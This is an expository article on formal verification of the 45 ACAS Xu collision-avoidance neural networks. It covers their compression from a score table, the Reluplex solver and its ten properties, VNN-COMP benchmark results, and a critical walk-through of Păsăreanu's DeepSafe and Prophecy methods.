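# Corina Păsăreanu's verification studies of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

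## The ACAS Xu networks and how they became a verification benchmark

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems developed to improve on TCAS, the alerting system on large airliners. The aircraft carrying ACAS Xu is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. Once a second, the system issues an advisory that clears the ownship to carry on or directs it to turn. In the 2010s, researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory compressed an early version of the system's decision table into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard test for software that proves properties of neural networks.

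Corina Păsăreanu is a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University who works on software verification. She and her colleagues tested two methods, DeepSafe and Prophecy, on the 45 networks. DeepSafe searches for regions of input where the advice stays consistent, and Prophecy extracts rules from the pattern of active and inactive neurons.

### The score table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the part of ACAS Xu that handles horizontal manoeuvres. It has five advisories to choose from: clear of conflict (COC), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

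- ρ, the distance from the ownship to the intruder
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's own heading, again relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the present state and the action taken. They attach penalties to collisions and to disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming then computes a score for every advisory in every state. In its standard form the calculation is

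Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for giving advisory a in state s (negative if there is a penalty), P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is taken over the advisories available in s′. A computer applies the equation repeatedly until the scores settle. This spreads the penalty for a collision backwards from collision states to the states that tend to lead to them, so each score reflects the expected course of the whole encounter.

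Because its sensors are noisy, the system works in flight with several possible states, each with a weight, and picks the advisory with the best weighted sum of scores. The sizes of the scores therefore matter as well as their order. The best score is the highest one in the table but the lowest one in the networks that researchers use for verification.

### From hundreds of gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

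Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers shrank it 180-fold by dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million states. Each state has five scores, so the reduced table holds 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

At 2 GB, this was still too much for certified avionics. Modern hardware can hold that easily, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on the computers aircraft already had. There is no formal limit for those computers, but Julian and colleagues put the workable size at under 120 MB.

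They first tried decision trees, which sort states by a series of threshold tests, but trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table's advisory in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up only 2.4 MB and disagreed in 2.02% of states. Such a network passes its inputs through layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the table's scores.

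Getting there required changing how the network is trained. Ordinary training minimises the squared error between the network's scores and the table's. This makes the scores close on average, but the advice can still be wrong, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score and a small error can swap them. Training the network as a plain classifier would preserve the order but lose the sizes of the scores, which the system needs for its weighted sums.

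Julian and colleagues trained the network with an asymmetric squared error. It penalizes an error more if the error makes the best advisory look worse or any other advisory look better, since such errors can change the advice. The extra factor for the best advisory is four times the factor for the rest, because every state has one best advisory and four others. With this loss the network preserved 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error.

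The fix also widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so the small corrections ACAS Xu adds to the scores during flight no longer changed the advice as they had with the table. The researchers had to retrain to account for those corrections.

The single large network was still too slow. It took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Deleting the weakest connections did not help enough, because the errors had doubled by the time 60% were gone. The researchers instead trained a separate network for each combination of previous advisory (five values) and τ (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds), 45 in all. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the array was slightly faster than the table.

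Since the choice of network now fixes the previous advisory and τ, each network has only five inputs. The versions that became the benchmark have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory. (Those in the 2018 paper are slightly narrower, with 45 neurons per layer.) Their size is easy to work out:

- first hidden layer: 5 × 50 weights and 50 constants, so 300 parameters
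- the next five layers: 50 × 50 + 50 = 2,550 each, so 12,750
- output layer: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

One network has 13,305 parameters and all 45 have 598,725, which at four bytes each comes to 2.4 MB again.

An engineer can, at least in principle, check the original table entry by entry, but the networks that compress it also produce scores for every point between the old grid points, and nobody can run them on all of those points. Although the networks did about as well as the table in millions of simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

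### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on the compression, also worked on a way to get such guarantees. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that takes a network and a property and either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. A property states that every input in a given region produces outputs that meet a given condition. Reluplex searches the region for a violation. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the region.

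Verification is difficult because each hidden neuron applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as max(0, x). A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if it is zero. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off reduces the network to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, solves efficiently. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every query.

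Reluplex gets around most of the combinations by letting the ReLU rule fail for a while:

1. It represents each hidden neuron by two variables, one for the sum that comes in and one for the value that goes out. The weights give linear equations between neurons, and the property gives upper and lower bounds on the inputs and outputs.
2. It sets all variables to zero and uses simplex steps to bring them within their bounds, ignoring the ReLU rule.
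3. It then picks a neuron whose two variables violate the rule and changes one of them to fit. If this pushes some other variable out of bounds, it goes back to step 2.
4. Along the way it tightens the bounds. If the sum coming into a neuron can only be positive, the neuron must be on; if it can only be negative, the neuron must be off. In both cases the ReLU rule for that neuron becomes linear and causes no more trouble.
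5. If one neuron has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into a case with the neuron on and a case with it off. It abandons a case as soon as the bounds contradict each other.

Katz and colleagues work through a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons that receive x and −x, and an output that adds their results. The solver must determine whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero, so the solver first raises the output to 0.5. This violates the output equation, which the solver repairs by raising the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5. That neuron's incoming sum is still zero, which violates the ReLU rule, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5, and x with it. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. The solver has therefore found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting.

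On the real networks, Reluplex did have to split, but after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds were often enough to settle all the others. Every result carries a small risk of error because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps (the exchanges of variables that drive the simplex method) and resets its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. This makes a wrong answer unlikely, but Katz and colleagues concede that it does not rule one out.

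### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 is about failing to alert. Suppose that

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead,
- it is flying almost straight at the ownship, with ψ at least 3.10 radians,
- the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

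In that case, the system must not declare the ownship clear of conflict (COC), so COC must not have the lowest score. The property held on all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. The test left out three networks for which the previous advisory was COC and vertical separation would last another minute or more, presumably because COC is a sensible answer there.

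Property 3 is a modest requirement. The aircraft it covers are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. A proof of the property rules out a glaring error in the network's output, but does not show that the ownship would have had time to turn.

Property 6 covers the opposite mistake, a needless alert. It requires COC to have the lowest score when the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the ownship's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The property applies only to the network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, with the ownship's speed between 100 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's up to 1,200. It covers a much larger region than property 3, and the proof took 50 hours.

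Six of the ten properties held on every network where Katz and colleagues tested them. Property 1, which caps the COC score when a much slower intruder is far away, held on 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which covers nearly the whole input space of one network.

The two failures are more instructive. Property 2 requires that COC never get the worst score when a much slower intruder is far away, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. Katz and colleagues decided afterwards that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but then the written property did not capture what the designers wanted, which limits how useful a proof of it would have been. The violation of Property 8 was a real defect. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak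 left, the network should advise either COC or weak left, and Reluplex found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already suggested that the network disagreed with the table here, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

They also tested local robustness at only five arbitrarily chosen points on one network. A network is locally robust at a point if it gives the same advisory for all inputs within a set distance of that point. DeepSafe addresses the problem of choosing these regions less arbitrarily.

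### Why the set became standard, and whether it still works as a test

In 2017, almost no other tool could answer these queries. Earlier tools built for neural networks had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

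The ACAS Xu networks had advantages as a benchmark besides their difficulty. Each network has only five inputs, so a person can plot its advice and see what a property means. The properties concern behavior that matters in flight, whereas most robustness tests concern small changes to the pixels of an image. Katz and colleagues also put their solver and experiments online, so anyone could run the same queries.

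The set is now a fixture of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. A tool has 116 seconds for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these results:

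| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 99.5% |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 86.6% |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 59.1% |

Three tools can now prove property 6 in less than two minutes, at least 1,500 times faster than the 50 hours Reluplex took. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, but nnenum achieved it without a graphics processor. Most of the leading tools rely on bound propagation. They take a whole region of inputs and compute upper and lower limits for every neuron, layer by layer. If the limits on the outputs settle the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into smaller pieces, where the limits are tighter, and tries again. When a network is small, PyRAT can split along the inputs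 themselves, which works far better with five inputs than with thousands of pixels.

The benchmark therefore no longer separates the best verifiers, though it still exposes weaker ones. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme results and declares a property true if it finds no violation, without proving it. This method gave 161 right answers and one wrong one on the ACAS Xu set, which shows that good sampling can work well in five dimensions.

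*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 186 ACAS Xu instances in the main track, with the same time limit. Entrants vote on which benchmarks go into that track, so at least half of them still wanted ACAS Xu included. By then, building a competitive verifier no longer took years. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build vibecheck, the runner-up across all benchmarks in 2026, in two months.

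The same competition also includes harder benchmarks derived from the ACAS Xu set. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, who consider many existing benchmarks either too easy or too hard, contributed ReluSplitter. It rewrites a network so that fewer neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region, without changing the function the network computes. This gives a solver fewer chances to use the shortcut in step 4 above. The ACAS Xu networks are one of its four sources. Two other sets of 50 instances each, called "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, use a new specification format that can express properties relating two networks, or two runs of the same network.

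## How DeepSafe finds and proves regions of consistent advice

The five local robustness checks by Katz and colleagues covered small neighbourhoods in one network and left nearly all of its five-dimensional input space unexamined. Checking more points would not show which points to check or how large each neighbourhood should be. A proof for too small a neighbourhood is of little use, but a neighbourhood that is too large crosses a boundary where the advice should change, and the solver then reports correct behaviour as a violation.

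*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose which regions to check. If many inputs with known labels lie close together and all have the same label, the inputs between them should probably have it too. DeepSafe finds such groups, draws a ball around the centre of each, and uses Reluplex to prove that the network gives the same advisory throughout the ball or to find a point where it does not. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) observes that most work on robustness still examines one input at a time.

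### Choosing the regions

DeepSafe builds on k-means, a standard method for sorting points into k groups. K-means starts with k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until no point changes group. It ignores labels, so a group can easily contain both points labelled COC and points labelled with a turn.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore run k-means repeatedly. The first run uses as many clusters as there are labels, which for ACAS Xu is five. They then rerun k-means on any cluster with more than one label, setting k to the number of labels in it, and repeat this until every cluster has a single label. In their two-dimensional illustration, this divides a scatter of stars and circles into three clusters of stars and two of circles.

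The ball that encloses a whole cluster has radius R, the distance from the centre to the farthest point. Near the edge, there may be few known points, and another advisory may be right. DeepSafe therefore replaces R with r, the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre.

DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n points and radius r, and checks the densest first. Gopinath and colleagues reason that a shared label is more trustworthy where known points are closely packed. But n/r divides by a length, not a volume. On an evenly spaced grid in five dimensions, n grows roughly with r⁵, so n/r grows roughly with r⁴ and the largest clusters rank highest. The ACAS Xu grid is not perfectly even, but the ranking probably still favours large areas of uniform advice over tightly packed ones.

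### One query for each wrong advisory

Suppose that a cluster has centre c, radius r and label l. For each other advisory l′, Reluplex searches for an input x that satisfies

‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≤ score(x, l)

The first condition keeps x in the region. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in the five inputs, because Reluplex can handle absolute values (|t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t)) but not the squares in straight-line distance. The second condition requires the wrong advisory to score at least as well as the expected one.

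Gopinath and colleagues print the second condition with ≥, which suits a classifier that selects the label with the highest score. The ACAS Xu networks select the advice with the lowest score, so the sign has to be reversed. The researchers must have reversed it in practice, since otherwise every point where the network gave the expected advice would have counted as a violation and no region could have passed.

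If Reluplex proves that no such x exists, the network never advises l′ in the region. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. If the proof succeeds for all four wrong advisories, the network advises l throughout the region, and they call the region safe.

Targeted robustness is useful because some mistakes are worse than others. If the correct advice in a region is a strong left turn, a strong right turn is a worse mistake than a weak left turn, which at least takes the aircraft in the correct direction. A proof that rules out only the strong right turn is therefore useful.

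The test is somewhat stricter than necessary for the guarantee. Suppose the solver finds a point in a COC region where COC scores 0.5, weak left 0.4 and strong left 0.3. The query for weak left fails at this point, although the network advises strong left, which has the lowest score. The region is not safe, but the failed query does not show that the network ever advises weak left there.

Small regions also help Reluplex, because DeepSafe can give it narrow limits on each input, which fix many neurons as on or off from the start. DeepSafe first checks the advisory with the next-best score at the region's centre, because Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves there is none. The queries are independent, so many can run in parallel.

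### Results on one network

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 networks, without identifying which. They had 2,662,704 labelled inputs, which the clustering sorted into 7,100 clusters with more than one point and 146 single points. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Reluplex ruled out all four wrong advisories | 18 |
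| It ruled out some and ran out of time on the rest | 9 |
| It ran out of time on all of them | 3 |
| It found a counterexample | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

The outcomes they list add up to 36, and they do not explain the other four. They also describe the network as having eight hidden layers of 300 neurons each, which is eight times as many hidden neurons as the benchmark networks have. This is almost certainly a mistake, since a benchmark network has eight layers, counting the input and output layers, and 300 hidden neurons in total.

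The twelve clusters with timeouts may be perfectly safe, and today's faster verifiers could probably settle most of them.

The six clusters with counterexamples needed more work, because a counterexample in the mathematical sense can be an encounter that nobody cares about. The networks' developers suggested a stricter criterion: a counterexample should have the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. Gopinath and colleagues ran two more checks on each of the six clusters, in which only the distance ρ and the bearing θ could vary:

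- In one check they fixed the heading and speeds at the values of the cluster's centre, and kept the radius r.
- In the other they fixed them at the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. This slice lies some distance d from the centre, so they reduced the radius to √(r² − d²), by Pythagoras, to stay inside the ball.

Neither check found counterexamples in two of the clusters. Counterexamples remained in the other four. The ACAS Xu experts accepted these as valid, but considered them small or borderline cases that were not interesting or crucial enough to worry about.

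That may be right, but it is hard to confirm from what Gopinath and colleagues published. In three of the four errors they illustrate, the network advised a strong turn opposite to the expected direction. In the fourth, it advised a strong right turn when it should have advised COC. Swapping left and right is harmless if the two turns are about equally good, as they may be when the aircraft meet nearly head-on. The preprint does not include the table's scores at those points, which would have settled the question.

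A later paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), reports a much higher count of 177 proved regions, 125 of them safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones. The run on 40 clusters cannot have produced this many, so the team must have checked many more in the meantime. The paper does not give the number of regions tried, so we cannot calculate a success rate to compare with the earlier 18 out of 40. The abstract of the peer-reviewed conference version of *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) mentions "many regions" but gives no figure. The later paper also corrects the network's size.

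DeepSafe did far worse on images. Gopinath and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784-pixel images, and none of the ten densest clusters was safe. Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong digit in eight of the clusters, and for all but one in the other two. ACAS Xu, with five inputs and large areas of uniform advice, suits DeepSafe unusually well.

### A sample contract

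Păsăreanu and colleagues published one proved region in full. They present it as a contract, which pairs an assumption about the input with a guarantee about the output so that proofs about a larger system can use it. In normalised units, the contract is

|ρ − 0.19| + |θ − 0.31| + |ψ − 0.28| + |v_own − 0.33| + |v_int − 0.33| ≤ 0.28 ⟹ COC

where v_own and v_int are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder.

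If every input in an encounter is 0.05 above the centre, at (0.24, 0.36, 0.33, 0.38, 0.38), the differences add up to 0.25, so the contract applies and the network will advise COC. If every input is 0.06 above the centre, at (0.25, 0.37, 0.34, 0.39, 0.39), the differences add up to 0.30 and the contract no longer applies, though the network may well still advise COC. A single input can move much further if the others stay at the centre. For example, ρ could rise from 0.19 to 0.47.

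The region's size depends on the normalisation, which Păsăreanu and colleagues do not specify. If they divided each input by its full range, as is common, the region extends 28% of the range in either direction along each axis. A Manhattan ball in five dimensions has a volume of (2r)⁵/5!, which for r = 0.28 is about 0.05% of the input space. Even 125 regions of this size, with no overlap, would cover less than 6% of it.

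The example may also be an easier case. In *SafeDNN*, a talk on her group's work at NASA, Păsăreanu summarised a later probabilistic analysis of ACAS Xu, which found that COC decisions were highly robust, while weak left, strong left and strong right were more vulnerable to small changes in the input. She and her colleagues do not break down the 177 regions by advisory, so it is unclear how many concern turns, where a mistake is more likely.

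### How much of a cluster a proof covers

The second test point is outside the contract, even though its straight-line distance from the centre is only √(5 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.13, less than half of 0.28. This is because DeepSafe formed the ACAS Xu clusters with straight-line (Euclidean) distance but proved the regions with Manhattan distance.

The Manhattan distance between two points is never smaller than the Euclidean distance, so every point within Manhattan distance r of the centre is also within Euclidean distance r. The region the proof covers therefore lies inside the cluster's ball. Gopinath and colleagues draw this conclusion correctly but print the inequality the wrong way round.

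The cost is in how much of the ball the proof leaves out. In two dimensions the Manhattan region is a diamond inside a circle and fills 2/π, or 64%, of it. In five dimensions the volumes are

- Manhattan: (2r)⁵/5! ≈ 0.267r⁵
- Euclidean: 8π²r⁵/15 ≈ 5.264r⁵

The proof therefore covers about 5% of the ball. The ball is smaller than the original cluster because DeepSafe had already reduced the radius from R to r. If the points fill the original ball evenly, r is five-sixths of R, and the proof covers about 2% of the original volume.

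Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof holds only for the part they checked, but they do not say how small that part is. Extending the Manhattan radius to √5 · r would cover the whole Euclidean ball, but the region would then be nearly three times as large as the ball, and so more likely to cross a boundary where the advice should change. They could instead have used Manhattan distance for the clustering too, as they did for the digits.

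With a fixed radius, one counterexample near the edge prevents the whole region from being verified. In a later version of the method, described in *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Păsăreanu instead use the solver to find how far from the centre the advice stays the same, and take that distance as the "verified radius".

None of these changes would produce a complete map of where a network is consistent. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) addresses the problem of listing every region where a property holds. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The paper's method instead produces a lower estimate of the safe area that holds with a stated probability.

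### Whether consistent advice is correct

DeepSafe's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels it starts from. The ACAS Xu experts gave Păsăreanu and colleagues a set of important values for each input. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on every combination of these values and used its advisories as the labels. They say the labels "were verified", but don't say how or against what.

If the labels come from the network, DeepSafe can report a region as safe even though the network's advice there is consistently wrong. Suppose that the network wrongly advises COC at several hundred neighbouring grid points. Those points form a COC cluster, and Reluplex may prove that the network advises COC throughout it. Gopinath and colleagues list a similar threat to their results, in which the cluster and the network agree on an incorrect label because the known data are not representative.

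The score table would have been the obvious check on the labels. A grid of 2,662,704 points for each of the 45 networks would total 119.8 million, almost exactly the number of states in the reduced table. The grid is therefore probably the table's own, in which case an independent label existed for every point. Some labels would have needed correcting. Julian and colleagues' single large network differed from the table in about 2% of states, and the same rate here would make roughly 54,000 labels wrong. Unless the team corrected such labels, its proofs show only that the network's advice is consistent within each region. Even a correct label only matches the table, which may have faults of its own.

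Clark Barrett, one of DeepSafe's four authors, later worked on a study that avoids the problem. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, takes its labels directly from the score table of an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones. It also tests 45 networks, whereas DeepSafe tested one.

The researchers grouped neighbouring grid points with the same label into boxes and sampled about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. When a box contained a counterexample, they split it and checked the pieces, stopping when each side of a piece was 5% of the full range. They then calculated the share of the volume in which the network provably agreed with the table's label. The median across the networks was 99.66% and the lowest was 67%. All 45 networks had counterexamples.

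## How Prophecy extracts and proves rules from neuron activations

Prophecy, which Păsăreanu's group introduced in 2019, groups inputs by which neurons they switch on and off. DeepSafe instead groups inputs that lie close together, although the network can process two nearby encounters quite differently and two distant ones in much the same way.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, define an activation pattern (they call it a decision pattern) as a list of neurons with a required status for each, on or off. Neurons that are not on the list can be either. A pattern σ is a rule for an output condition P if

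σ(x) ⟹ P(F(x)) for every input x

where F is the network. For ACAS Xu, P might be "COC has the lowest score". A proved rule is a contract, like the one from DeepSafe, except that its assumption concerns neurons and not distances. The number of known inputs that satisfy a pattern is its support.

### Patterns as regions of input

Once a neuron in the first hidden layer is known to be on or off, its output is either its incoming sum or zero, both of which are linear functions of the inputs. The next layer takes weighted sums of these functions, which are also linear. The same is true of every later layer, as long as the pattern fixes every neuron in the layers before it.

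Each fixed neuron puts one linear condition on the inputs: w·x + b > 0 if the neuron is on, or w·x + b ≤ 0 if it is off. Both w and b come from multiplying out the weights of the earlier layers. The inputs that meet all the conditions form a convex region, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Gopinath and colleagues call a rule an input property if its pattern includes every neuron that feeds into the ones it mentions. Such a rule always describes a convex region, which makes it easy to check, but the region is often tiny. A pattern that fixes all the neurons in the network may match only one known input and a few close neighbours.

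A layer property fixes the on/off statuses of neurons in only one layer. In the input space, it describes a union of convex regions, one for each combination of statuses in the earlier layers. An ACAS Xu network has 200 neurons before layer 5, so a pattern at that layer could cover up to 2²⁰⁰ regions, though most of those combinations of statuses can never occur.

### A two-input example

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, four hidden neurons (here a to d) and two output scores. Unlike in the ACAS Xu networks, the higher score determines the network's decision.

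- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b)
- d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

For the input (1, −1), a is 2, b is 0, c is 1 and d is 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network chooses class 1.

The pattern "a on, b off" requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which describes the quarter of the plane below both diagonals. Since b is zero, c receives 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d receives its negative, so d is off. Then y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂). Every input in this quarter therefore gets class 1, so the pattern is an input property.

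The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both satisfy "a on, b on", but (1, 0) gets class 1 and (4, 3) gets class 2, so this pattern is not a rule for either class. One layer later, the pattern "c on, d off" separates the two inputs. This layer property covers all the inputs that get class 1, which are the whole quarter-plane and the part of the "a on, b on" region where b is less than 2.5a.

### Two ways to find patterns

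Gopinath and colleagues find input properties by iterative relaxation, which starts from one input with the desired output and loosens its pattern:

1. Record the status of every neuron for that input, and ask Reluplex to prove that this full pattern guarantees the output. If it does not, add the output condition to the pattern as extra linear conditions, and stop.
2. Drop the requirements on the last hidden layer and check again. Continue backwards, one layer at a time, until the proof fails.
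3. Restore the layer where it failed, and try dropping its neurons one by one. Keep a neuron only if the proof fails without it.

Starting from the input (1, −1) in the small network, Prophecy can drop the requirements on c and d but must keep those on a and b. Without "b off", the pattern would include (4, 3), which the network assigns to class 2. Without "a on", it would include (−2, 1), which switches every neuron off and leaves the two scores tied.

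The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, or 56 for an ACAS Xu network. That is far fewer than checking every possible pattern would require, but each call can take hours.

Prophecy uses decision-tree learning to find layer properties with less computation. It runs the network on many known inputs and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on, then trains a decision tree to predict the output from these on/off states. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern. Prophecy discards any pattern that a known input contradicts, ranks the rest by support and sends the best to Reluplex.

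If Reluplex finds a counterexample, Păsăreanu and her colleagues tighten the pattern by fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same status for all the supporting inputs. If that fails too, they fix the whole layer to match one supporting input. If that also fails, they give up on the pattern.

### Results on one ACAS Xu network

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to the network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. Training the trees took four and a half minutes. They report 25 layer patterns in total, but this is the number of rows in their table, which has one row for each combination of layer and advisory. The rows add up to 44,971 patterns. Those at layer 5 were as follows:

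| Advisory | Patterns | Largest support |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 834 | 109,417 |
| Weak left | 776 | 120 |
| Weak right | 1,139 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 1,745 | 2,097 |
| Strong right | 1,590 | 2,133 |

(The COC figure comes from their text. The table has 109,147, probably because of swapped digits.)

One COC pattern fits 28% of the known inputs, while the best pattern for weak left fits 120 of them. A few rules can therefore summarise much of the network's COC advice, but its turning advice is spread across thousands of patterns that each fit few inputs.

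The large COC pattern is the only layer pattern they describe verifying. It had to be tightened twice, after which the proof took less than five minutes. They do not give the support of the tightened pattern that Reluplex proved, so the figure of 109,417 applies only to the original pattern the tree learned.

They also turned the learned pattern into input properties by adding the statuses of all the earlier neurons, and proved 3,600 of these in an average of one minute each. This left only the 50 neurons of the last hidden layer free, which probably explains the speed. The properties cover 5,532 known inputs, an average of about one and a half each. If Reluplex had been able to prove the layer pattern as learned, all 3,600 would have followed from it.

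An input property at layer 5 consists of 250 inequalities, too many for a person to make sense of. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for a box inside the region these inequalities define, with a lower and upper limit for each input. A condition such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 5 holds throughout a box if it holds at the corner where the left side is largest, with x₁ at its upper limit and x₂ at its lower limit. So each inequality becomes one linear condition on the limits, and a linear programming solver can find the widest box that satisfies them all.

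As with DeepSafe, a proof does not show that the advice is right, so the researchers showed some of the results to ACAS Xu experts. One box that the experts validated gives COC when

- the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away and 1.684 to 2.5133 radians (96 to 144 degrees) off the ownship's nose,
- ψ = −2.83 radians,
- the ownship's speed is 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second and the intruder's is 300.

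The advice makes sense because the aircraft are moving apart almost everywhere in this box. But two of the five inputs are fixed, so the box is a thin slice of the input space.

Another result came from taking one input and dropping its values one at a time for as long as the rest still guaranteed the pattern. When the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the ownship and flying almost the opposite way, the network gives COC whatever the two speeds are. The experts confirmed that this was valid and new to them. It makes sense because two aircraft flying away from each other will not meet at any speed.

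### Splitting a proof at layer 5

Layer patterns can also shorten proofs. Let A be a region of inputs and B the claim that COC has the lowest score. Instead of proving A ⟹ B directly, Gopinath and colleagues look for a layer pattern σ such that

A ⟹ σ and σ ⟹ B

The proof of A ⟹ σ needs only the part of the network up to the layer where σ is defined. The proof of σ ⟹ B does not involve A, so it can be reused for several properties with the same B.

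They tried this on three properties (an erratum later corrected the definitions), and the same layer-5 pattern fitted best each time. The properties correspond to the list by Katz and colleagues as follows:

| Closest property in the 2017 list | Reluplex alone | With layer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10: COC for a distant intruder | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 6: COC for an intruder well off the nose | stopped after 12 hours | longest job 2 hours 10 minutes |
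| 1 and 2: a distant, much slower intruder | 5 hours | longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 6 is an exact match. Katz and colleagues tested property 10 on a different network. The last row uses the same region as their properties 1 and 2 but requires COC to have the best score, whereas property 2 only requires that it not have the worst.

In the property 10 region, all 195 known inputs satisfied the layer-5 pattern σ, but Reluplex could not prove σ ⟹ B until the pattern specified the status of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. That proof then took five minutes, and A ⟹ σ took two. Splitting the proof worked because at least 48 neurons keep the same status throughout the region. A solver that computes tight enough bounds can find this without a learned pattern. Such a strict pattern is also harder to reuse, since another region would have to produce the same 48 statuses.

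The other two proofs were more complicated, because the pattern fitted only 5,276 of 7,618 known inputs in one region and 256 of 441 in the other. For each input that fitted, the researchers took the statuses of the neurons up to layer 5 and separately checked the part of the region where the neurons have those statuses. This took an hour for property 6 and six minutes for the slow-intruder property. They then computed boxes inside the parts already checked, divided up the rest of the region and checked the pieces in parallel. The times of 2 hours 10 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes are for the slowest single jobs.

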